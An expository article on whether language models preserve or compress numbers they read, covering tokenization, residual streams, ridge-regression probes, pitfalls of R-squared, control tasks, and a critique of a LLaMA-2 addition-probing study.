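# Do Language Models Keep or Compress the Numbers They Read? Evidence from Linear Probes

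## How a number enters a language model and how a probe reads it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Between input and output, it represents the text only as vectors called activations, each a list of a few thousand numbers, which it computes layer by layer. If a prompt contains a price or a date, the activations have to carry that number in some form for the model to copy it, compare it or calculate with it. A linear probe measures how well they carry it. A researcher runs many prompts with known numbers through the model, saves the activations, fits a weighted sum of their coordinates to predict the number, and tests it on numbers not used in the fitting. This requires access to the activations, so most of the work uses open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose developers publish the parameters.

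Researchers disagree about whether probing experiments show that models preserve numbers accurately or compress them. Part of the disagreement is about what these words mean, and it is easier to sort out after following one prompt, "price 482, quantity 37", from the text to the probe.

### Splitting the digits into tokens

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with an integer ID. The ID is unrelated to the number's value. In Llama 3, for example, the string 9 has ID 24 and the string 10 has ID 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*).

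Most tokenizers use some variant of byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). Which numbers get their own token is haphazard, so 710 may have one while 711 does not. In GPT-2, only 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 are single tokens, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) probed those.

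Developers have since set rules for how numbers are split into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and Singh and Strouse together cover most of the model families used in probing studies, and Cacioli gives token counts for Gemma.

| Rule | Models | 482 | 37 | 8302080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges by frequency only | GPT-3, GPT-J, OLMo (2024) | irregular | irregular | irregular |
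| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma | 4, 8, 2 | 3, 7 | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 |
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 482 | 37 | 830, 208, 0 |

*IGC* (2025) points out that because Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the whole number. The token 830 stands for 830 when it is alone and for 8,300,000 at the start of 8302080. To measure how grouping from the left affects arithmetic, Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas, which force the tokenizer to group from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, so the gain probably came from the grouping and not from the familiar look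 of numbers with commas.

The tokenizer also affects what a model learns about numbers. *Convergent Evolution* compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The remainders of numbers after division by 2, 5 and 10 became readable from the vectors when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups, but not when it gave most six-digit numbers a token each. Findings about how language models represent numbers therefore depend partly on the tokenizer.

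### Embeddings and the residual stream

The model keeps a table with one vector, the embedding, for every token in the vocabulary, and the token's ID selects the row. The number 482 enters Llama 3 as one vector and Qwen as three, one for each digit. Qwen uses the same row for the 2 in 482 as for the 2 in 12 or 37,002.

From there each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream before layer $\ell$,

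$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between positions: each attention head computes how much weight to give every position and adds a mixture of what it finds there. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Unrolling the two equations gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

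where $h_0$ is the embedding. So the original vector for 482 is still a term in the sum at the last layer. That does not guarantee that anyone can get it back out, since later terms can cancel it or bury it under other material.

### Why researchers probe the last token

In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the activation at the 4 is identical at every layer for 482, 417 and 4,000,000 after the same opening words. A probe at the 4 therefore cannot recover the number, whether or not the model compresses it. The 2 in 482 is the earliest position where the model can combine all three digits. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) similarly probes the activation at the last token of each place name or person's name. Later positions can also hold the information. In the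 same paper, probes for the publication date of news headlines did better on a full stop added after the headline.

In Qwen, the vector at the final digit represents only a 2 at the embedding output, and it contains no information about the 4 and the 8 until attention adds it. The claim that early layers preserve the number is therefore nearly trivial for Llama 3 but substantive for Qwen.

Researchers call the joining of pieces detokenization. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed it as the first of four stages in processing a prompt. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that removing the first layer severely damaged predictions, while removing a middle layer did much less harm. Attention in early layers also went disproportionately to the five preceding tokens, as would be expected if those layers join neighbouring pieces.

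*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) describes this process in more detail. Busigin and Pinter took English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B's tokenizer and split them artificially. The model rebuilds something close to its own vector for "poor" from the pieces "po" and "or", but it mostly fails to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the late-layer vector moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the second block, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. In pairs that shared the first piece and differed in the second, copying the attention output made almost no difference, while copying the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings over a signal about the earlier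 piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already in place.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Two-piece words needed up to Layer 2 to close 80% of the gap, and six-piece words needed up to Layer 6, with the intermediate positions passing information along. Across twelve models, joining took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode positions by rotation (as in Llama) and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position (as in GPT-2).

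None of these words was a number, which matters because the model can attach a meaning to "poor" as a unit, whereas the value of 8302080 has to come from its digits and their places. Busigin and Pinter took their words from English word lists. Their design would also work for 482 in Llama 3, which has a token for the whole number and tokens for its parts.

More direct evidence comes from Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They placed numbers of two to six tokens in news text, ran Llama 3.2 1B on it, and tried to recover every token of each number from the activation at its last token. They recovered the token immediately before the last with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A more general-purpose decoder applied to the same activations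 recovered tokens only up to two positions back, and then only about half the time, so the results depended considerably on the choice of decoder. Even where the activation at the last token lacks an early token, that information may still be present at the early token's own position, where attention can retrieve it.

### The probe and the experiment

For a single activation $h$, a linear probe predicts the number as $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$: multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up, add a constant. To find the weights, the researcher stacks the activations of $n$ prompts into a matrix $A$ with one row per prompt and the true numbers into $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which chooses

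$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error. The term with $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. It is included because activations have so many coordinates, 4,096 in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in the 70B version. With 4,096 adjustable weights and only a thousand integers to fit, a plain regression can usually match every training value exactly, whatever the activations contain. The penalty limits this overfitting. It also pulls predictions towards the average of the training numbers, so if a probe slightly underestimates large numbers and slightly overestimates small ones, the compression may come from the probe rather than the model.

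An experiment usually runs as follows.

1. Write prompts with known numbers, "price 482, quantity 37" and several thousand like it, run them through the model, and save the activation at the last token of the number after every layer.
2. Divide the data into a training part and a test part. Štefánik and colleagues kept the numbers themselves apart, so that no number in the test set occurred in training. If 482 appears on both sides in different sentences, the probe can simply have memorised it.
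3. Fit the weights on the training part for one layer. Gurnee and Tegmark set $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, that is, by predicting each training case from all the others.
4. Score the predictions on the test part, most often with R-squared, whose pitfalls need a discussion of their own.
5. Repeat for every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

The way the data is split for training and testing can change a probe's results considerably. Gurnee and Tegmark, who probed for the coordinates of places, also tried leaving one entire country at a time out of the training data. For Llama-2-7B, the error on those places rose from 0.071 to 0.170, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The probe still placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from one another, but not at the right coordinates. The corresponding test for numbers would leave out a whole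 range, say 400 to 499, and check where the probe places 482.

### Four things "the model preserves the number" can mean

Write $h(x)$ for the activation that the number $x$ produces in a fixed sentence. A claim that the model preserves $x$ may be any of these:

- Distinctness: different numbers always give different activations, so $x \neq x'$ implies $h(x) \neq h(x')$.
- Linear readability: one set of weights gives $w \cdot h(x) + b \approx x$, including for numbers outside the training set.
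- Even spacing: the distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ is proportional to $|x - x'|$.
- Use: later computation depends on the part of the activation that carries $x$, so that changing it changes the output to match. A probe cannot establish this alone, because it may be reading a leftover that no later layer touches.

A model can give every number a distinct vector without making the numbers linearly readable. Suppose it placed the integers from 0 to 999 at different points around a circle in a plane. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates would rise and fall like a wave, so no linear probe could read the value across the whole range. Linear readability also does not require even spacing, because a probe can use one direction in which the value grows steadily and ignore others in which the activations change irregularly. If a probe recovered every number exactly, all the vectors would have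 to be distinct. An approximate probe does not guarantee this, since its estimates could typically be off by three even if 482 and 483 had the same vector.

Compression can be lossy, logarithmic or both. Lossy compression makes some numbers indistinguishable. If 482 and 483 share an activation, for example, no decoder can separate them. Logarithmic compression spaces numbers unevenly. Cacioli tests two formulas for the distance between numbers, $|x - x'|$ and $|\log x - \log x'|$. The distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 480 to 490 under the linear formula, but is about 34 times larger under the logarithmic one. Taking a logarithm loses no information, because exponentiating recovers the original number. Even a linear probe would do passably on the logarithm. If a model held the integers from 1 to 1,000 only as a logarithm along one direction, the best linear probe would still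 account for about three quarters of their variance. But where noise or rounding is large compared with the gap between neighbours, logarithmic compression also becomes lossy, starting with large numbers because they are closest together.

The spacing between numbers need not depend only on their values. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge the similarity of pairs of integers. A mixture of logarithmic distance and edit distance captured the answers. Edit distance is the number of characters that must change to turn one string into another, so 482 is at a distance of 1 from both 483 and 982.

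### Why the probe is linear

A more flexible probe might recover more, but Barez and colleagues warn that a probe that is flexible enough can construct the property from unrelated features or noise, in which case its score reflects the probe's flexibility rather than the model.

The transformer's architecture also supports the use of linear probes. Every attention head and MLP begins by multiplying the residual stream by fixed matrices, as does the last step, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. So if a linear probe finds 482 along some direction, any later component could read it in its first operation. This is slightly inexact because a normalisation step rescales the vector before each component. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) formalise the argument as a theorem that if a linear map recovers a feature in every context, the relevant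 part of the activation must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts.

In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a periodic pattern and the linear probe succeeded. Ordinary language models end in a linear step, but their middle layers contain MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function after their first matrix multiplication and could therefore use a number in a form that a linear probe misses. A linear probe's success is therefore good evidence that a number is easy to access, but its failure is only weak evidence that the number is absent.

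A probe's accuracy also depends on what the researcher trains it to predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their clearest example is a small model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. For a number in a prompt, the researcher can similarly choose to predict its value, its logarithm or its last digit.

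## What an R-squared close to 1 shows

R-squared compares a probe's squared errors with those of a baseline that ignores the activations and always answers with the average of the test numbers. With $y_i$ for the true numbers, $\hat{y}_i$ for the probe's predictions and $\bar{y}$ for the average,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. A probe can do even worse on held-out numbers, which makes R-squared negative. Researchers sometimes also report the correlation between the predictions and the true numbers. Correlation is a less strict measure because it isn't affected by whether the predictions are too high overall or too spread out. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports an experiment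 on Llama-3.1-70B in which the correlation was 0.72 but R-squared was −0.49.

### From R-squared to errors

The root-mean-square error, called the typical error from here on, is the standard deviation of the test numbers multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. Integers spread evenly from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of about 289, so an R-squared of 0.99 means a typical error of about 29. The last column of the table gives the share of numbers that rounding would recover if the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero.

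| R-squared | Typical error | Rounded to the right integer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 29 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 9.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.9999 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 | 42% |
| 0.999999 | 0.29 | 92% |
| 0.9999992 | 0.26 | 95% |

A probe that recovered only the hundreds digit, and so predicted 449.5 for every number from 400 to 499, would have an R-squared of 0.99. If it also recovered the tens digit, its R-squared would be 0.9999. A model could therefore lose the last digit of every number it reads, which is lossy compression, and a probe on its activations could still reach 0.9999. Probes on addition prompts in LLaMA-2 gave close estimates like these but rarely recovered the exact number.

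A modest R-squared can also go with excellent recovery, because squaring the errors gives a few large misses most of the weight. A probe that returned the exact number for 99 prompts in 100 and a random integer for the other would score only 0.98. In a milder case, Lei and Cooper estimated the activation for each chemical element from the activations of the other elements, put the estimate into the model, and recorded the atomic number it then produced. When they assumed that the elements lay along a straight line, R-squared was 0.89 and 38% of the answers fell within 2 of the true number. Assuming a spiral instead lowered R-squared to 0.82 but raised the share of answers within 2 to 72%. Exact recovery and the typical error are more informative than R-squared about whether a model keeps its numbers.

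### How range and digit count raise the score

Suppose a probe has a typical error of 29 whatever range of numbers it is tested on. Its R-squared is then about 0 for numbers from 0 to 99, 0.99 for numbers from 0 to 999, and 0.9999 for numbers from 0 to 9,999. A researcher can raise the score just by testing a wider range.

Mixing numbers of different lengths has a similar effect. Suppose numbers of one, two, three and four digits are equally common in the test set, and evenly spread within each length. A probe that knows only how many digits a number has does best to answer with the average for that length, which is 5, 54.5, 549.5 or 5,499.5. Its mean squared error is the average of the variances within the four groups, about 1.70 million. The variance of the whole set is about 7.01 million, so

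$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1.70}{7.01} \approx 0.76.$$

This probe gives the same answer for 101, 482 and 999, and its typical error is about 1,300. If the target is the logarithm of the number, failing to distinguish numbers of the same length lowers R-squared even less. In base-10 logarithms, the variance among numbers of the same length averages 0.071 and the total variance is 1.37, so R-squared is about 0.95, but the probe's answer is still typically off by a factor of about 1.85.

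Digit count is also easy for a model to represent. Qwen uses one token per digit, so a probe at the last digit could recover the count from information about how many digits came before, without any information about which digits they were.

Logarithmic targets are still common. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits ridge probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number, to compress the range and emphasise relative size. Without the logarithm, the largest numbers would dominate the squared error. But a score on logarithms measures how well the probe recovers relative size. In the mixed set above, an R-squared of 0.99 on the logarithm corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.31, so the probe's estimate for the number 482 would typically fall between 368 and 631. Scoring each digit length separately removes the confound with digit count. Otherwise, a researcher can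 report the R-squared that digit count alone would achieve on the same data.

### Why the test needs unseen numbers

With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 number tokens to fit, a linear probe can work as a lookup table. Let $A$ hold the embeddings of the tokens, one per row. The rows are generally linearly independent, and then for any list of 1,000 target values $Y$ the weights

$$w = A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} Y$$

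give $Aw = Y$ exactly. The targets can be the true values, or they can be nonsense, with 482 assigned to 17 and 483 to 905. In both cases R-squared on the training numbers is 1. It follows that a perfect fit on numbers the probe has already seen shows only that their vectors are linearly independent, which random vectors would be too.

Adding prompts does not stop a probe from memorizing a target for each number if the same 1,000 numbers recur in different sentences. In an early layer of Llama 3, the activation at 482 still consists largely of its embedding, so a probe can learn the target from "price 482" and repeat it for "distance 482". Splitting the data by number prevents this because the probe is then tested only on numbers it was not trained on.

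Testing a probe on unseen numbers is a weaker safeguard when the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Even if 482 is missing from the training data, many training numbers will have a 4 in the hundreds place, an 8 in the tens place or a 2 in the units place. If the activation is roughly a sum of one vector per digit and place, thirty vectors cover every number from 000 to 999. The probe can map the first digit of 482 to 400, the second to 80 and the third to 2, and add them up. The place values are then in the probe's weights, and the model need not have represented 482 as a quantity. A researcher could check for this by assigning a random value to each digit in each place, training the probe to predict the sum of these values, and testing it on unseen numbers. If the probe did as well on this target as on the real one, that would show that the activation preserves the digits, but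 not whether it represents magnitude.

A probe's success on unseen numbers is stronger evidence of learned structure when the numbers are single tokens, as in Llama 3. Token IDs don't indicate a number's value, so a probe that wasn't trained on 482 can predict its value correctly only if the language model's training has arranged the vectors in some systematic way.

### Wallace and colleagues' probes of 2019

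Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test with unseen numbers in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* They shuffled the integers in a range, trained probes on 80% and tested them on the other 20%. The study compared several kinds of vectors that language software used at the time. Word2Vec and GloVe have one fixed vector per word, while ELMo builds its vectors from characters and BERT from word pieces.

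The table gives the typical errors of their linear probes on two ranges. The R-squared values are conversions that assume evenly spread test numbers.

| Vectors | Error, 0 to 50 | R-squared | Error, 0 to 999 | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 0.11 | 275 | 0.09 |
| Word2Vec | 4.2 | 0.92 | 29 | 0.990 |
| GloVe | 3.2 | 0.95 | 23 | 0.994 |
| ELMo | 1.2 | 0.993 | 22 | 0.994 |
| BERT | 3.2 | 0.95 | 64 | 0.950 |

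Random vectors should score 0, since nothing connects the training numbers with the test numbers. The 0.09 is probably chance, because when Wallace and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe, the error on random vectors was 293, slightly worse than answering with the average. The other scores are clearly not chance. Nobody had trained Word2Vec or GloVe on the values of numbers, yet a single direction in their vectors orders integers up to 999 that the probe was not trained on.

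Wallace and colleagues concluded that the vectors contain fine-grained information about magnitude, but the linear probe did not recover the numbers precisely. Even for ELMo, which had the best results, the probe's typical error was about 2% of the range, and rounding its predictions would recover roughly one number in fifty. The ELMo results also show the effect of range, because R-squared is nearly the same in both columns although the error is eighteen times larger in the second.

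The probes also failed outside the range of their training numbers. Wallace and colleagues trained probes on integers from −500 to 500 and tested them from −2,000 to 2,000. The predictions from Word2Vec mostly fell as the true numbers rose, and those from BERT stayed near the largest training value. The probes may be at fault, since other researchers had found that neural networks in general have difficulty outputting values beyond those in their training data. Whatever the cause, a high R-squared on a random 20% of the integers is weak evidence about numbers outside the training range.

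### Random targets

A low score for random vectors rules out one trivial explanation of a high score. Researchers use several other controls, and the best known comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which word has which tag.

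A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on grammar but more than 21 on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. This difference is another argument for linear probes, although the 71.2% shows how much a linear probe can still memorise. Cutting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 64.0% and left its accuracy on real tags almost unchanged, at 97.0%.

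For numbers, the equivalent is to assign each integer a random value and keep it fixed across sentences, so that 482 always has the target 17. If the probe predicts these values in new sentences about as well as the true ones, it is using a lookup table. The control is informative only when test numbers also occur in training. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words that the probe saw in training, plus lucky guesses. If every test number is new, the control score will therefore be at chance whatever the probe has learned.

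Control tasks can also change how layers compare. On real tags, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe exploits word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. Word identity may also affect the results when a study splits its data by sentence and finds that numbers are most readable in the earliest layers, because token identity is also easiest to read there.

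*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later repeated the random-tag task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all the probing methods. Memorisation therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. If a probe learns random values for 1,000 integers and repeats them correctly in new sentences, the activations must differ from one integer to another. A high control score counts against the claim that a probe has found magnitude, but it supports the weaker claim that different numbers have different vectors.

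Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea behind control tasks. They argue that if a probe is supposed to measure how much information the activations contain, the best probe is the most accurate one, however flexible, because every weaker probe underestimates the amount. They also prove that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about a word's grammar as the sentence itself. The activations are computed from the sentence, so they cannot add information, and under this assumption they lose none. They consider the assumption mild because activations are lists of real numbers, and it is practically impossible for two sentences to produce exactly the same ones.

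The proof implies, almost by definition, that information about 482 survives at every layer when all token positions are considered together. It does not account for the limited precision with which computers store activations, and its conclusion can fail at a single position, such as the 4 in 482. The argument still shows why linear probing is useful, since a probe measures how easily a linear decoder can recover the number rather than only whether the information is present.

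Information can also be more or less easy to access. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose scoring a probe by both its final accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it, such as the amount of training data. If integers lie along a straight line in activation space, a probe can find the line from a few dozen of them and predict the rest, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for every integer. Plotting R-squared on unseen numbers against the number of training integers would therefore distinguish a line from a lookup table more clearly than a single score at 80%.

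### Shuffled labels

Recent studies of language models more often shuffle the labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) probed for a model's estimate of the hidden state of a random process and found a high R-squared on held-out data. To check that the probe could not have fitted just any target, the study shuffled the labels across the training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and tested it on examples with correct labels. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports R-squared values near 0 with shuffled answers and near 1 with correct ones.

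Shuffling resembles a control task but rules out much less. In a control task, 482 always has the same wrong value, so a probe can score well by using a lookup table. After shuffling, 482 is 17 in one prompt and 640 in the next, so no probe can score well, and one that only looks up numbers passes this test too. Near-zero scores after shuffling therefore exclude only gross problems, such as a scoring error or evaluating the probe on its training data.

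### Untrained models, other positions and the prompt itself

Wallace and colleagues also ran their tests on an untrained network, a convolutional network with random weights that reads numbers character by character. With a three-layer network as the probe, the typical error on the range 0 to 999 was 9.7, which is an R-squared of 0.999. The same kind of probe gave larger errors for ELMo (13.5), GloVe (13.8) and BERT (29.0). Random filters still respond differently to different digits, and the probe can learn the place values by itself.

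If an untrained model scores well, the result cannot be credited to training. The score does not refute the claim that numbers survive in the activations, and may even show that they survive without any training. The tokenizer determines how demanding this comparison is. Untrained embeddings of single-token numbers are random vectors, so a probe fails on unseen numbers, but an untrained model that receives digits could do well for the same reason as the convolutional network.

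Changing the token position tests whether a probe could predict the numbers from the wording of the prompts. *Functional Subspace* replaced the vectors at the answers with vectors from neutral tokens in the same prompts, such as line breaks and the letters "Q" and "A", and R-squared fell to nearly 0. A number-probing study can use the token just before the number, whose activation is the same for "price 482" and "price 37". If a probe there scores above 0, the wording must help predict the numbers, perhaps because prices in the dataset tend to be larger than quantities. Tokens after the number do not work for this test, since attention may have copied the number there.

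Researchers can also fit a baseline to the text alone, without the language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the activations with counts of short character sequences in the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies the idea to published Llama-2 probes. For each dataset, it fits simple decoders to fragments of the names in the prompts and treats the best held-out score as a floor. The amount by which the Llama-2 probe exceeds this floor is what the model adds, through knowledge from its training or through computation. The method needs only the inputs, labels and data splits, so it also works for other kinds of input, including game records.

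When a number is written in the prompt, a linear decoder given each digit and its place can compute the value exactly, so a good enough version of this baseline scores 1 and no probe can exceed it. The comparison with text then shows that the model has added nothing, as one would expect if it merely preserves its input. Deliberately limited baselines are more useful here. One given only the digit count scores 0.76 in the mixed set described earlier, and one given only the hundreds digit scores 0.99 for integers up to 999. A probe has to beat these baselines before its score can count as evidence that the model keeps the whole number.

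### Can a linear probe reach 1?

Scores may also look worse than they are. Lei and Cooper argue that a linear probe cannot reach an R-squared of 1, even with a perfectly trained model and a large enough dataset. If they are right, a shortfall of 0.02 does not show whether the model has lost information.

Lei and Cooper studied Llama models answering questions about chemical elements, such as the atomic number of magnesium. Their argument is about the last layer, where a matrix turns the last activation into token scores. They used the pseudoinverse of this matrix to work backwards from the tokens for 1 to 50 to an approximate activation for each. Then they fitted a linear regression from these fifty vectors to the numbers 1 to 50 and got an R-squared of 0.98. They reason that real activations can at best approximate the fifty vectors, so a probe on real activations cannot have an R-squared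 above 0.98.

The lookup problem undermines this conclusion. Fifty vectors with thousands of coordinates each are generally linearly independent. If these are, an unrestricted linear map can fit the numbers 1 to 50 exactly, as it could any other fifty values, and the missing 0.02 must come from how Lei and Cooper fitted or scored the regression. They may, for example, have penalized large weights or tested on numbers left out of the fit. They mention limitations of the fitting method as a possible cause, along with semantic noise and imperfect alignment between the vectors and the values. If the fitting method is the cause, other probes may score above 0.98.

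A probe can introduce error of its own. In one condition, Wallace and colleagues replaced the vectors with a single coordinate, the base-10 logarithm of the number, which identifies every number perfectly, so all the error came from the probe. Their three-layer network still had a typical error of 11 on the range 0 to 999 (an R-squared of 0.9985) and 276 on the range 0 to 9,999 (an R-squared of 0.991). They tried many variants of the network and had difficulty training any of them on large ranges.

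The argument about the last layer also does not apply to earlier layers. In "price 482, quantity 37", the activation at 482 has to help predict what comes next, and it does not have to resemble the activation that would make the model write 482.

R-squared could have a real ceiling below 1, but showing that takes different evidence. With 10,000 integers and 4,096 coordinates, an exact fit is no longer guaranteed, so any errors left by the best fit without a penalty would show that the relationship is not exactly linear. Two numbers with the same activation would also impose a limit. Exact recovery doesn't require a score of exactly 1, because rounding removes errors below one half. But Lei and Cooper's limit would be a serious obstacle. On the numbers 1 to 50, an R-squared of 0.98 means a typical error of 2, and rounding would recover only about one number in five. A linear probe that reliably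 returned unseen numbers exactly would therefore disprove a general limit of this kind.

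## Addition prompts in LLaMA-2: close estimates, few exact recoveries

In January 2024, three researchers at Peking University posted *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), a study that used linear probes to read numbers of up to ten digits from LLaMA-2. They concluded that language models compress numbers and may lose precision in the process. After several revisions, they published the study a year later at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, as *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025). The published version added controls and tests of whether the model uses the numbers.

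### The problems and the probes

Every prompt was an addition question, such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 problems for each length from two to ten digits, with both numbers in a problem the same length. They trained the probes on 80% of the 9,000 problems and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The models were LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, all of which use one token per digit.

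The published version reports probes for three quantities. Two probes predict the first number, $a$, and the second number, $b$, each at that number's last digit. The third predicts $o$, the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, at the last token of the prompt. All three are ridge regressions with penalty $\lambda = 0.1$, and they predict the base-2 logarithm of the number. Zhu and colleagues used logarithms for numerical stability, because the numbers range from 10 to almost 10 billion. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model itself spaces numbers logarithmically.

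The training and test sets were split by problem, not by number. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so practically all of those in the test set also occur in training. If the split was random, so do about 59% of the three-digit numbers, 9% of the four-digit numbers and almost none of the longer ones. Memorisation could therefore help with at most about a fifth of the test set.

### Correlations near 1, few estimates within 1%

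Correlation and out-of-sample R-squared were very high for both inputs at every layer. In a 2024 revision, Zhu and colleagues plotted the scores by layer on axes with these ranges:

| Probe for | Correlation | R-squared | Estimates within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.9975 to 1 | 0.970 to 1 | up to 35% |
| Second number | 0.997 to 1 | 0.965 to 1 | up to 20% |

The length of the numbers could explain most of this. On these problems, a probe given only a number's digit count would reach a correlation of 0.995 and an R-squared of 0.990, with estimates typically off by a factor of 1.8. The plotted correlations are slightly above that baseline, but the R-squared axes extend below it, which is possible because R-squared is the stricter measure.

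Because arithmetic needs precise numbers, Zhu and colleagues also measured what they call approximate accuracy. They converted each prediction back from the logarithm and counted it as correct if it was within 1% of the true number. Approximate accuracy stayed below 50% at every layer. The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, so it would count every underestimate as correct. A probe that underestimates about as often as it overestimates would then score at least 50%, so the reported scores were presumably computed with the absolute value.

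The 1% margin allows larger absolute errors for larger numbers. An estimate of 4,820,000,000 can be off by 48 million and still count, while an estimate of 12 has to be within 0.12, which is stricter than rounding to the nearest integer. Approximate accuracy therefore doesn't measure exact recovery, and it can be low even when most estimates are close. For example, an R-squared of 0.9999 on these logarithms would mean a typical error of 6%, and about 13% of the estimates would be within the margin if the errors followed a bell curve.

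A probe can also score below 50% even if the model has lost no information. Suppose the activation kept the length and every digit perfectly, as a sum of one vector for the length and one for each digit in its place, counted from the left. A linear probe would then add up one contribution per digit, so changing the second digit from 0 to 9 would always raise its estimate by the same amount. But the base-2 logarithm rises by 0.93 from 10 to 19 and by only 0.14 from 90 to 99. The best linear probe would therefore have a typical error of about 5% and put only about a quarter of its estimates within 1%, which is roughly the range of scores in the study.

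Fitting the probes may also have added error. The probe for LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 weights and was trained on 7,200 problems. With those numbers, a regression with a negligible penalty can have a typical error about 1.5 times that of the best linear probe.

The models' answers are another reason to doubt that they lose the numbers. In the first version, Zhu and colleagues noted that the probes had trouble recovering even small numbers in problems that the models solved correctly. A model generally needs every digit of two four-digit numbers to add them correctly. When it succeeds and the probe fails, the digits must be available at other token positions or in a form that this probe cannot read.

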